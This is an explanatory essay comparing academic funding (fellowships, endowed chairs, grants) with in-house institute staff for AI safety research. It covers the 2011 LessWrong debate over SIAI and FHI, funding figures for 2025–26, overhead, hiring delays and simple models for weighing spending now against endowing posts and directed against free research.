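# Academic funding versus in-house research for AI safety: how fellowships, endowed chairs and institute staff compare

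## What are the ways of paying for AI safety research, and how did the choice arise?

AI safety research is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some of it is technical work on how AI systems behave, including whether they do what their users intend and whether people can tell when they don't. The rest is about governance, meaning how society controls these systems through law, company policy and international agreement. Philanthropists, governments and AI companies pay for AI safety research.

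Funders can pay for AI safety research in two main ways. Academic funding supports people whom a university employs or enrols: doctoral students, postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a doctorate) and professors. In-house research is done by salaried staff at a non-profit institute, company or government body that sets their agenda. The two overlap slightly, since some institutes are part of universities. But they differ in who can tell a researcher to work on something else, and many of their differences in cost, recruitment and independence follow from this.

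### The instruments

A PhD fellowship pays a doctoral student's tuition and living costs, usually for up to five years. The student agrees on a topic with a supervisor, so a funder shapes the work mostly by choosing which students to fund. A postdoctoral position is shorter, often about two years, and the hiring professor or institute usually has more say over the topic.

A project grant pays for a piece of work while the researchers stay with their current employer. One example is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025. "Alignment" here means getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners included economists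 at Yale and MIT, a team at Stanford, and LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, so project grants can support both academic and in-house research. Awards typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Applicants propose the topics, and the funder influences the research by choosing which proposals to reject.

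When a grant goes to a university, the university keeps part of it, called overhead, for buildings and administration. An independent institute also needs rent and accountants, but it pays for them from its own budget, so the donor covers the same kind of cost under another name.

A donor pays for an endowed chair once. The university invests the gift permanently and pays a professor out of the yearly return. The gift must equal the chair's yearly cost divided by the payout rate, which is the share of the endowment that the university spends each year. At a payout rate of 4%, for example, a chair costing $200,000 a year needs a gift of $5 million. The professor normally has tenure, a permanent post that the university can end only for serious cause. The donor can choose the chair's field when making the gift, but cannot later tell the professor what to study or withdraw the money.

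A training fellowship is a mentored research placement that lasts several months and is not part of a degree. The work depends heavily on the mentor. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from the fellowship programme MATS, describes an unusual version in which fellows join a funder as junior grantmakers, investigating proposals and identifying what new organisations are needed.

Staff posts are in-house research in the strict sense. The employer chooses the agenda and the people, and the post lasts as long as the employer has money and still wants the work. At a non-profit, this gives donors considerable leverage. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, currently has one funder, and $52 million of its $160 million grant depends on hiring success and computing needs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. A company pays its safety staff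 from revenue or investors' money, and a government institute depends on a budget that ministers can cut.

A single funder can use several of these methods at once. OpenAI employs its own safety researchers, but in February 2026 it also gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* says it did so because no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and beneficial for everyone.

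The table sets out the usual terms. Individual contracts vary.

| Instrument | Who employs or hosts the researcher | Who picks the topic | How long the money lasts | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD fellowship | University (as a student) | Student and supervisor | Up to about five years | University, for lack of progress; funder, at the end of the term |
| Postdoctoral post | University | Hiring professor or institute, with the postdoc | Often about two years | University, when the contract runs out |
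| Project grant | Existing employer, academic or not | Applicant proposes, funder selects | Length of the project | Funder, by not renewing |
| Endowed chair | University | Professor, within a field the donor named | Indefinitely | Almost nobody, once the holder has tenure |
| Training fellowship | Training programme or mentor's organisation | Mentor, with the fellow | Some months | Programme |
| Staff post, non-profit | Institute | Institute's leaders | While donors renew | Institute, or donors by withdrawing |
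| Staff post, company | Company | Management | While the company wants the work | Company |
| Staff post, government | Public body | Institute's leaders, within an official remit | While the budget lasts | Institute, or ministers through the budget |

### The 2011 exchange

In 2011 donors argued over the two routes on LessWrong, a web forum where many readers already took AI risk seriously. The obvious candidates for their money were two small organisations, the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid its own staff and belonged to no university. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. FHI, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was part of the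 Faculty of Philosophy until its closure in April 2024, which *The Misfit Prodigy* recounts.

The two institutes were not far apart in size. The Singularity Institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned $80,000, and the other full-time staff it listed earned between $36,000 and $60,000. The numbers for FHI are second-hand and come from the comments on Kaj_Sotala's (2011) *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, which compared the two institutes' output. David Althaus worked out there, from an FHI annual report, that FHI's budget for 2008–09 was roughly £462,000, or $711,000. About half came from an Oxford research school and half from a few philanthropists.

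Much of the argument goes back to an earlier post, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, which grew out of an evening's discussion at a workshop. The post offered a deliberately crude model. One AI researcher, whom chance selects from the whole field, makes the decisive discovery, and humanity survives only if that researcher takes safety seriously. Let A be the probability that someone builds such an AI, R the fraction of researchers whom a hundred good papers would win over, and C the cost of one paper. Each dollar then reduces the risk by

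A × R / (100 × C).

The post set A at 10%, R at 30% and C at $100,000, its estimate of the cost of a year of a graduate student's time, including recruitment and management. That comes to 3 × 10⁻⁹ per dollar. The post converted this to a little over two expected lives saved per dollar in a population of seven billion, but the multiplication gives about 21. The error matters little, because commenters thought the model far too generous anyway. For instance, the model assumes that a careful researcher always succeeds in building a safe system. According to the post, the practical problem was that no organisation then had the staff, expertise and money to hire students and produce much research.

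A commenter whom later replies identify as Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach. He argued that if persuading researchers to be careful were enough, nearly all effort should go into publicity and academia. But a worried researcher may not be able to build a safe system, and one who gives up leaves the field to the next in line. He thought academic persuasion would gain a little time, but that the real work was to assemble a team that would spend years on the underlying problem. Another commenter reached nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that universities have far more clever people than the Singularity Institute would ever employ, and already pay them to think about what interests them. This commenter thought it would be an enormous gain if even some of them took up the problem.

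The disagreement is partly about what kind of work AI safety requires. An institute looks like the natural thing to fund if the work needs a small group following one plan for years, but universities' large number of researchers matters much more if the work can be split into many questions that different people can approach in their own way. In 2011, neither side had much evidence for its view because so little research existed.

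In a related exchange about FHI, Carl Shulman, a frequent commenter on both institutes, wrote that about $200,000 would fund a postdoc for two years, including salary, benefits, office space, support services and travel. That is about $100,000 per researcher-year (one researcher working full time for one year), the same as the earlier post's figure for a graduate student.

Shulman said that new hires did not on average match Bostrom's productivity, partly because academics rarely take up a new research agenda. This explanation is almost certainly Shulman's too, since it comes in the reply to a question about Shulman's claim. A sceptic answered that hardly anyone at FHI besides Bostrom and Anders Sandberg seemed to work on AI risk, and that surely much less than half of an extra donation would reach the subject. Shulman guessed that FHI gained one researcher as good as Sandberg or Toby Ord,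 another member of the institute, from every two or three hires, and that the good ones tended to stay. Kaj_Sotala credits both this guess and the price of an appointment to Shulman. Together they imply a price of $400,000 to $600,000 for the two or three two-year appointments it takes to find one strong researcher. This rough figure rests on one person's impression of a handful of people.

Later work in economics gives the remark about academics some support. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) reports an estimate that scientists would expect roughly $4 million before changing their research by 30%, far more than any of the usual grants from the US National Institutes of Health. But the estimate comes from scientists' choices about which grant competitions to enter, and a postdoc at the start of a career may well change direction for less money.

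Bostrom himself replied, and gave a different explanation for FHI's scattered output. He said the institute had too little unrestricted money and no guarantee of future money, so it had to chase academic grants and do some work for them that was less relevant to the problems it wanted to study. He added that it would be unfortunate if donors then held that work against it. When asked how much of an unrestricted dollar would go to research the questioner cared about, he answered "a high fraction".

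Bostrom was asking for money, and his explanation is not quite compatible with Shulman's. If grants were pulling FHI's researchers off course, unrestricted gifts would correct that, but if the researchers were following interests they had brought with them, the gifts would mostly fund more work on those interests. Bostrom half conceded the second point when he described the choice between a weaker candidate with a long record in the area and a slightly stronger one who might do irrelevant work. Nobody in the exchange had the data to show how much each cause mattered.

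Donors could get around this by earmarking their gift. FHI could then create a post on machine intelligence, and donors could follow what its holder produced. One commenter supposed that this would take a very large sum, but another pointed out that $200,000 would be enough and that several donors could pool it.

Overhead also came up. Althaus could trace only about £180,000 of FHI's budget to salaries and asked where the remaining £280,000 went. Shulman replied that it probably went to conferences, travel, pension contributions, and "taxes" to the university and the department for facilities. The university also took a share of many grants. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the Singularity Institute, nonetheless thought the two organisations were complementary. Oxford gave FHI credibility and access to funds, while the Singularity Institute had more freedom from academic conservatism.

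### The money in 2025 and 2026

Althaus and Muehlhauser have both since become grantmakers. Althaus co-founded what is now Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit that makes grants in the field. Muehlhauser recommends grants at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is nearly 300 times the two rival budgets of the 2011 exchange combined.

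Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some commitments cover several years of spending. A grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, covers two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three.

The other funders are much smaller, and the figures for them are rougher. Most of these figures come from the funders' announcements or from estimates based on them, and some money may be counted twice because funders also give through one another.

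| Funder | Given or committed in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Funder's own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $350 million | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | About $250 million | Estimate from grants and plans so far |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million | $100 million | Funder's stated plan |
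| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million | $20–40 million | Funder's stated plan |
| Schmidt Sciences | About $10 million | About $20 million | Estimate |

By these numbers, the six moved just under $500 million in 2025, with about 70% coming from one organisation. The 2026 total would be around $1.75 billion if every expectation held.

Larger sums may follow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a forecast by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that wealth from AI will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast covers giving to all causes, and it depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic had done so by late November, according to Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen worries that the leading AI companies could instead lose about 80% of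 their value within two years. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are heavily exposed to AI too. A crash could hit several of the field's main funders at once, along with the institutes and universities they support.

Few funders publish how their money divides between universities and institutes. The grants that Coefficient Giving highlighted in 2026 went largely to organisations with their own staff. Three of these, Resolution, Redwood and Epoch, account for almost $300 million. The highlighted grants are weak evidence about the whole portfolio, because the announcement that featured them was also meant to encourage people to found new organisations. Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on academic research, made 27 AI safety grants in 2025, totalling about a sixteenth of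 what Resolution alone may receive. These totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety staff.

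## What does the same sum of money buy, and how soon?

A donor with $20 million for AI safety research, an eighth of what Resolution may receive, could endow a chair, pay for PhD fellowships, or pay salaries at an institute. What each option buys depends on a few assumed prices, some much more certain than others.

### Twenty million dollars, three ways

If the university pays out 4.5% of the chair's $20 million endowment each year, the chair receives $900,000 a year. After five years it has received $4.5 million, or 22.5% of the gift, and the $20 million is still invested. The assumed rate is ordinary, perhaps slightly low. Cambridge Associates' *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Review of Endowments* puts the median at 4.5% or a little above in most years, while NACUBO, an association of American university finance officers, found an average of 4.9% for 2025. If the professor's salary and benefits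 take $300,000 a year, the other $600,000 can pay for students, postdocs and computing.

Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) records a grant of about $2,325,000 to support eight doctoral students in machine learning over five years, or about $290,000 per student. If other fellowships cost the same, supporting 68 students for five years would use up $20 million.

Institute staff are the hardest to price. At an assumed $300,000 per researcher-year, including salary, benefits, rent, managers and computing, the $20 million buys 67 researcher-years, or about 13 researchers for five years. The $300,000 is a round guess, not an average from institutes' accounts, but university pay offers a rough check. In February 2026 the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group at Berkeley, offered a base salary of $124,200 to $156,000 for a research scientist, according to UC Berkeley's *Assistant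 Research Scientist* (2026). UMass Amherst's *Faculty Recognition*, a guide to named professorships, estimates that $60,000 of endowment income pays for only about $43,000 of salary, so benefits add about 40%. At that rate, the Berkeley scientist costs $174,000 to $218,000 before office space, management and computing. So $300,000 is plausible, though probably too low for an institute that tries to match company salaries.

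At these prices, a year of a student's time costs about $58,000, roughly a fifth as much as a year of a staff researcher's. Fellowships therefore buy more research per dollar if the average student does more than a fifth as much useful work as the average staff member. This threshold is harder to meet than it sounds, because students spend part of their time on courses and some will move to other subjects. The cost per student is low partly because it excludes the supervisor's salary, which the university normally pays.

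The endowed chair is much slower. At $300,000 per researcher-year, its income supports three researchers at a time, or 15 researcher-years in the first five years, compared with the institute's 67. The chair catches up after about 22 years, whatever researchers cost, because the catch-up time is one divided by the payout rate.

| Route | Changed assumption | What $20 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Payout rate of 4% | $800,000 a year; 20% of the gift spent after five years |
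| Chair | Payout rate of 5% | $1 million a year; 25% spent after five years |
| Chair | University matches the gift in full | $1.8 million a year; $9 million spent after five years |
| PhD fellowships | Price 30% higher than in 2019 | 52 students |
| PhD fellowships | University adds 10% overhead | 62 students |
| PhD fellowships | University adds 60% overhead | 43 students |
| Institute staff | $200,000 per researcher-year | 20 researchers for five years |
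| Institute staff | $500,000 per researcher-year | 8 researchers for five years |

The staff figure varies most, but at any plausible payout rate, less than a third of an unmatched endowment would reach research within five years. Investment growth adds only a little. The endowments in NACUBO's survey earned an average of 7.7% a year over the ten years to 2025. If that continued, a fund that pays out 4.5% a year would grow by 3.2% a year, and the first five payments would total $4.8 million instead of $4.5 million. Inflation would offset most of the difference.

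### What a chair costs, and whether it adds a professor

Endowed chairs in AI vary widely in price. UC Irvine (2025) established one with $2 million from the software company SAP. Georgetown's cost $13.7 million, nearly seven times as much, according to Barone (2025) in *$13.7M gift establishes endowed Computer Science chair focused on artificial intelligence*. The University of Toronto's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Hinton Chair has $20 million behind it, half from Google and half from the university. Google's *We’re celebrating Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel-winning legacy with the University of Toronto* gives the amount in Canadian dollars, so the total is about US$14 million, close to the price of Georgetown's chair.

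Chair prices vary mainly because "chair" can mean a whole job or a supplement to one. UC Berkeley's *Policy on Philanthropic Gift Fund Minima* (2017) sets a minimum of $3 million for an ordinary chair, which pays part of a full professor's salary and some research and teaching costs. For at least $6 million, a donor can cover the full salary of an untenured professor in a new post, although the university must separately approve the post.

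| Chair | Gift | Yearly income at a 4.5% payout | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton Chair, Toronto | C$20 million | C$900,000 if all of it is endowed | A new recruit and research funds |
| Bertrand Chair, Georgetown | $13.7 million | $616,500 | A new professor |
| Full post, Berkeley | $6 million or more | $270,000 | A full salary for an untenured professor |
| Ordinary chair, Berkeley | $3 million or more | $135,000 | Part of a salary, plus research and teaching |
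| Hasso Plattner Chair, UC Irvine | $2 million | $90,000 | Courses, research projects and computing |

A rough check supports the Berkeley prices. Harvey Mudd, a small Californian college, expects to pay a new assistant professor of AI $115,000 to $135,000 for nine months' work (*Segal Endowed Professorship in AI*, 2026). Benefits at 40% bring that to $161,000 to $189,000, which needs an endowment of $3.6 million to $4.2 million to fund permanently. The gift must be larger if the professor is senior or needs a research group. The Hinton Chair's holder will lead a scientific group with a $20 million budget (Hemmadi, *Google gives University of Toronto $10M for new AI role*, 2025). Since Toronto describes part of the money as additional research funds, some of it may reach research faster than an endowment's payout would. The University of Chicago is seeking nearly $200 million to recruit,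 retain and support 20 scholars who use AI in their fields, or about $10 million each, but the total includes wider spending on research and teaching.

A smaller gift usually puts a new name on an existing post. According to a 2019 memo reproduced in UMass Amherst's guide, a $2.5 million chair there yielded $120,000 a year, or about $86,000 of salary after benefits, which was not enough to hire a full professor. The memo therefore recommends giving the title to a professor already on staff for perhaps five years, with extra pay or research money to make outside offers less tempting. Other universities distinguish new posts from existing ones by price or title. Juniata College's *Faculty Support* sets the gift at $3 million for a new professorship and $1 million for an existing one. Linfield University's *Policy on Named, Endowed Distinguised Faculty Positions and Honorifics* uses "chair"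 for an added post and "distinguished professorship" for an honour given to someone already there.

A large gift for an endowed chair does not necessarily bring a new researcher to the university. The University of Washington gave its Simonyi chair, part of a $10 million gift, to Noah Smith, who already held another named professorship there (University of Washington, *$10 million gift from Charles and Lisa Simonyi establishes AI@UW*, 2025). Oxford matched a donation to create the permanent Ashall Professorship, then appointed Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist already in the department (University of Oxford, *Oxford establishes Ashall Professorship in Artificial Intelligence following Ashall donation*).

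Such a gift can make little difference to what would have happened anyway. If the holder would have stayed without it and the payout replaces salary that the university was already paying, the university can spend the freed money on something else, which may have nothing to do with AI. The gift does more if it keeps someone who was about to leave, or pays for students the professor could not otherwise have taken on. A full match doubles the chair's income and cuts the 22-year wait to 11, but some of the matching money might have gone to computer science without the gift.

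There is no going rate for a chair specifically in AI safety, because permanent chairs with "AI safety" in the title are very rare, and possibly none exists. The nearest is probably the Rees Feinberg Professor of Global Risk at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which has a multi-million-dollar endowment, according to the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*. CSER also studies other risks, including pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. A $10 million gift from the law firm K&L Gates in 2016 funded professorships in ethics and computational technologies at Carnegie Mellon University. Toronto has given five-year chairs in "technology and society" to two AI safety researchers, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, according to the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*. Both were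 already professors there. The University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* advertised a job with "AI safety" in its title, but the post is junior and pays £45,413 to £55,755 a year.

### Overhead

Universities quote overhead as a percentage of a project's direct costs, such as salaries and equipment, so a 60% rate takes $60 out of every $160, or 37.5% of the whole grant. NEA's *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* (2025), a brief from an American teachers' union, says that some institutions have negotiated rates above 60% on US government grants. The average on National Institutes of Health research grants is much lower. In the 2023 fiscal year it was about 35%, with about $9 billion going to overhead and $26 billion to direct costs (NIH, 2025). Federal agencies have tried to cap the rate at 15%, and legal challenges to the caps were still running when the NEA published its brief in September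 2025.

Private foundations mostly pay less overhead. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overhead to 10% of direct costs, so a $110 grant may include at most $10 of overhead. A university that passes part of the money to another organisation may not charge overhead on that part. Carnegie Mellon University's *Foundation Relations Administrative Fee Information*, a list for its staff, gives rates of 10% for the Gates Foundation and 20% for the Ford Foundation, and shows that several smaller foundations pay no overhead.

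A $20 million project grant leaves $12.5 million for direct costs at a 60% indirect-cost rate, $14.9 million at the NIH average, $17.4 million at 15%, and $18.2 million at Coefficient Giving's cap. The $5.7 million difference between the highest and lowest amounts would pay for 19 researcher-years at the assumed institute price.

However, a cap on overhead does not reduce the university's actual costs, so the university has to cover whatever the foundation doesn't. Under a pilot described in Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs*, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and its engineering school have required at least 15% overhead on foundation awards since November 2025. They accept money from a funder with a lower cap only if the researchers recover the shortfall in another way, such as charging part of a professor's normal salary to the grant. With a 10% cap, the shortfall on $1 million of direct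 costs would be $50,000. The funder then pays some of what it saves on overhead as a direct cost.

The $300,000 assumed for a staff researcher already includes the institute's overhead. Salary and benefits at the Berkeley rates account for $174,000 to $218,000 of it, and the remainder equals roughly 40% to 70% of that amount. Some of the remainder would go on computing, which is a direct cost of research, and the rest on rent, accountants and managers. An institute's overhead could therefore easily exceed the 10% that universities may charge Coefficient Giving. Giving What We Can, which runs a donation platform, caps overhead at 10% when it funds a particular project, but its *Policy on indirect costs* puts grants for an organisation's entire operations in a different category. Comparing a university's overhead rate with an institute that quotes no rate will make the institute look cheaper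 than it is.

Academic prices can still be legitimately low because the university already employs the professors. In December 2025, Pascal Poupart at Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi at Carleton won $412,500 over two years from Coefficient Giving to make AI agents safer (University of Waterloo, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025). The work involves both professors, their doctoral students and a postdoc. Our donor's $20 million would pay for 48 such grants. At an institute, $412,500 would buy less than one and a half researcher-years, although the professors presumably give the project only part of their time.

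### How long the money waits

A new professor can take more than a year to arrive. When Georgetown announced its gift in September 2025, the search was already under way, and the university hoped the professor would start in autumn 2026. It posted the vacancy that November, according to Georgetown University's *Open Positions* (2025), and still listed it as open in September 2026. According to *Harvey Mudd Establishes New Endowed Professorship* (2026), Harvey Mudd College opened a national search when it announced its new AI professorship in March 2026, and the job begins in July 2027, more than 15 months later.

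If the $20 million chair also stood empty for 15 months, and the university held back the income until the professor arrived, only $3.4 million would reach research within five years of the gift, or 17% instead of 22.5%. Giving the chair to someone already on the staff avoids the wait but adds less new research.

Doctoral students need longer to train but start work sooner. A student who enrols in autumn 2027 will normally finish around 2032. Some of the research appears well before then, and a funder can save time by choosing students who are already enrolled. But a funder who mainly wants to increase the number of fully trained researchers has to wait for most of the five years.

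An institute can usually move faster. Advertising, interviewing and waiting for the new employee to work out a notice period might take three to six months. A university can also be quick when it hires research staff on short contracts instead of professors. The Berkeley safety group, for example, advertised in early February 2026 for a start that spring. If the institute's hiring delay averaged six months, its 13 researchers would complete 60 researcher-years in the first five years instead of 67, and the unspent money would be available later. This assumes that the institute can find 13 good people at once. Coefficient Giving apparently doesn't assume that hiring will succeed, since it made part of Resolution's grant depend on it.

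### Spending early or endowing a post

Whether these delays matter depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it arrives in ten years, a chair will have paid out less than half the gift by then, and most of the donor's money will have been in shares and bonds while the research was needed. If it arrives in fifty years, the chair will have paid out more than twice the original gift, while the fellowships and salaries will have ended more than four decades earlier.

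A simple model makes the trade-off more exact. Suppose that each year carries the same probability, h, that advanced AI arrives, and that safety research after that date is useless. Suppose also that the endowment keeps pace with inflation, and that all the projects start at once. A chair with payout rate p can then expect to spend

p / h

times the gift before AI arrives. A programme that spends its money evenly over five years can expect to spend

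(1 − e^(−5h)) / 5h

times the gift.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Average wait | Chair, at a 4.5% payout | Five-year programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 225% of the gift | 95% |
| 5% | 20 years | 90% | 88% |
| 10% | 10 years | 45% | 79% |
| 20% | 5 years | 23% | 63% |

Spending now and endowing are about equal if advanced AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, which means an average wait of 20 years. A donor who expects it sooner than that should spend now, while one who expects it later has a case for endowing. The assumption about inflation is fair because NACUBO notes that many endowments aim to earn inflation plus about 5%, roughly enough to cover what they pay out.

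In the model, a dollar of research is equally useful in every year, but donors could reasonably value early research more or less than later research. Some considerations favour spending now. Early research has time to influence later work, and a student who graduates in 2032 may do decades of research beyond what the fellowship paid for. Money may also be scarcer now than later. If AI wealth adds anything like the $40 billion a year to American philanthropy that Berger forecasts, a safety group in 2035 may have many more potential donors than one has today.

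On the other hand, researchers working close to the arrival of advanced AI can study the systems that matter, while researchers today may spend years on problems that turn out to be irrelevant. There may also be too few good candidates to absorb a large sum at once. And advanced AI may arrive gradually, with society spending decades learning to control increasingly capable systems. It would need people who understand those systems throughout, and a permanent professor can train one group of students after another. A donor who thinks this more likely has less reason to worry that only 22.5% of the gift is spent in the first five years.

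Permanent doctoral places are also expensive. Funding one at $58,000 a year takes an endowment of $1.3 million. The $20 million could endow 15 such places or immediately fund 68 students.

### Chairs with an end date

A donor can also pay for a chair for a fixed number of years, which combines a professor's standing with faster spending. A ten-year chair takes ten times its yearly cost, if the money is spent evenly and interest is ignored, while a permanent one takes about 22 times its yearly cost at a 4.5% payout. If a professor and a small group need $500,000 a year, a permanent chair takes $11.1 million, so the $20 million pays for one and leaves $8.9 million. The same $20 million would pay for four ten-year chairs, and half of it would reach research in the first five years.

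Several universities have chairs of this kind. The trading company XM is funding one in AI at the University of Cyprus for ten years, at a total cost of more than €1 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *XM funds ten-year artificial intelligence chair at University of Cyprus* (2026). A permanent chair with the same funding, about €100,000 a year, would need an endowment of about €2.2 million. Waterloo appointed Amir-Hossein Karimi, an assistant professor there, to a five-year chair in "trustworthy AI" with $100,000 a year for research, according to the University of Waterloo's *New O’Donovan Chair to lead AI research in trust and safety* (2025). The university announced the appointment in mid-August 2025 and it began on 1 September, so an internal appointment can take effect in weeks.

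A donor can also fund the early years of a permanent chair before the endowment arrives. Ken Kulju, a Penn State graduate, has promised $3 million in his will for a professorship in finance and is giving $250,000 over five years so that it can start now, according to *New professorship to fuel research at the intersection of finance and AI* (Cropp, 2026). The five-year gift provides $50,000 a year, while the bequest would yield $135,000 a year at 4.5%. This professorship, too, went to someone already on the staff.

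A strong candidate with other offers may not want a five-year job. To avoid this problem, the University of Victoria in Canada has promised that the holder of its new chair in AI and cultural change will move to a regular faculty post after five years, according to Columbia University's *Aspiration Research Chair in AI and Cultural Change*. This is attractive to a donor because five years of funding leads to a lasting post that the university then pays for. But a university will agree only if it wants a permanent professor in the subject anyway.

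Local rules can also restrict how a chair is funded. Berkeley allows "term endowments", which a university invests and spends over a limited period, but not for chairs or professorships. Funding a post for a fixed term also doesn't guarantee that the person will stay for all of it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, gave Cambridge $1 million. The institute's support let CSER offer its next director, Matthew Connelly, a five-year post from that July, according to the institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023). Connelly left before the five years were up, and CSER has since appointed a new director.

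## Who decides what is studied?

A donor who pays for a year of a researcher's time needs the researcher to spend it on AI safety. An institute's director can require this, but a tenured professor can change subjects at any time. Directors may also try to influence researchers' conclusions, which is a different kind of pressure from choosing their topics.

Most researchers like to choose their own problems and want more money to give that up. A donor who wants to control the topics therefore has to pay more, and has to judge when that control is worth the extra money.

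### When direction pays

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models the choice between university and company research for products such as new drugs. The two differ in the model by who picks the project, so it also fits a non-profit institute that directs its staff.

Research in the model has several stages and is worth nothing until all of them succeed. At each stage there is a useful line of work, which succeeds with probability p, and an alternative that does nothing for the project. Researchers may find the alternative more interesting or better for their reputation, and they learn which line they prefer only after seeing the previous stage's results. They prefer the useful line with probability a. An academic who is free to choose follows that preference, so the stage succeeds with probability a × p, while directed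 staff always take the useful line and succeed with probability p.

The staff want more pay in return. Let z be the amount that would compensate a researcher for doing the less appealing work. At the time of hiring, nobody knows whether the researcher will have to do it, so the salary rises by z times the probability, which is (1 − a) × z. If reaching the next stage is worth W, directing the researcher adds (1 − a) × p × W to the expected payoff. Direction therefore pays when

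(1 − a) × p × W > (1 − a) × z,

which simplifies to

p × W > z.

The variable a drops out because an employer has little to gain from giving orders to an academic who nearly always picks the useful line, and that academic would also ask for little extra pay to accept orders.

W is small in the early stages because many later stages can still fail, and it grows as the research nears completion. In the model, early work therefore belongs in universities and late work with employers, never the reverse.

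For example, suppose a line of research has five stages, each taking one researcher one year and having a 50% chance of success, and the finished result is worth $16 million. A free academic costs $100,000 and prefers the useful line three times out of four. If z is $400,000, staff need an extra $100,000, so each costs $200,000. The calculation works backwards from the last stage, because the value of finishing one stage depends on the expected return from the next.

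| Stage | Value of success at this stage | Expected return from directed staff, after wages | Expected return from a free academic, after wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (last) | $16 million | $7.8 million | $5.9 million |
| 4 | $7.8 million | $3.7 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $1.65 million | $1.3 million |
| 2 | $1.65 million | $625,000 | $519,000 |
| 1 (first) | $625,000 | $112,500 | $134,000 |

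At the last stage, the donor gains almost $2 million by paying to direct the research. At the first stage, success is worth so little that the academic's lower salary matters more than their occasional work on other topics. The two options are equally good for the donor when success is worth $800,000.

The result is sensitive to the salary gap, which is probably smaller in practice than in this example. Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Scott Stern of new biology PhDs with several job offers, which found salary differences of roughly 20–30% between jobs that gave scientists more and less freedom. With a 25% gap, staff would win at all five stages. Aghion and colleagues argue that such studies miss the scientists who care most about freedom, since they never apply for directed jobs. An employer cannot easily attract these scientists by promising them freedom, because it will be tempted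 to break the promise once they have joined. In the model, a university is valuable because it can make this promise credibly, partly through tenure.

The model so far gives the alternative line no value, which understates the benefit of letting academics follow their curiosity. In another version, the alternative sometimes starts an entirely new line of research. Directing researchers is then worthwhile only if p × W is greater than z plus the expected value of these new lines. If the alternative in the example had a 10% chance of starting something worth $5 million, free academics would be the better choice at the first two stages instead of only the first. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 venture-backed companies, in which only one changed its core business between its first business plan and three years after its stock market listing. They call this suggestive, and it is only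 that, since a company may have good reasons to stick to its plan.

### When the manager may be wrong

AI safety research often produces nothing to sell, so the value of a finished result has to be measured by what a donor would pay for it. A donor who thinks the research could prevent a catastrophe would pay a great deal. In the model, the more valuable the result, the earlier the stage at which directing researchers becomes worthwhile. If the result in the example were worth $160 million, institute staff would be the better choice at every stage, so a donor who sees the stakes as that high should nearly always fund an institute.

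That conclusion depends on the manager knowing which line of research is useful. In Aghion and colleagues' model, managers who lack the information to choose let the scientists decide, which is how the model accounts for companies such as 3M and Google that have given some employees a day a week for their own research. But managers in the model who do give orders are never wrong. In AI safety, experienced researchers disagree about whether whole areas of work are useful, so a director may well assign everyone to the wrong area.

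A small change to the model covers this case. Let q be the probability that the manager picks the useful line, and keep the salary gap at $100,000. Direction then pays when

(q − a) × p × W > $100,000.

If the manager is always right, direction pays only when success is worth more than $800,000, as before. The threshold rises to $1.3 million if the manager is right 90% of the time, and to $4 million at 80%. At 75%, the manager does no better than the academics, so direction never pays, however much success is worth. A donor should therefore compare the manager's judgement with that of the researchers who would otherwise choose for themselves.

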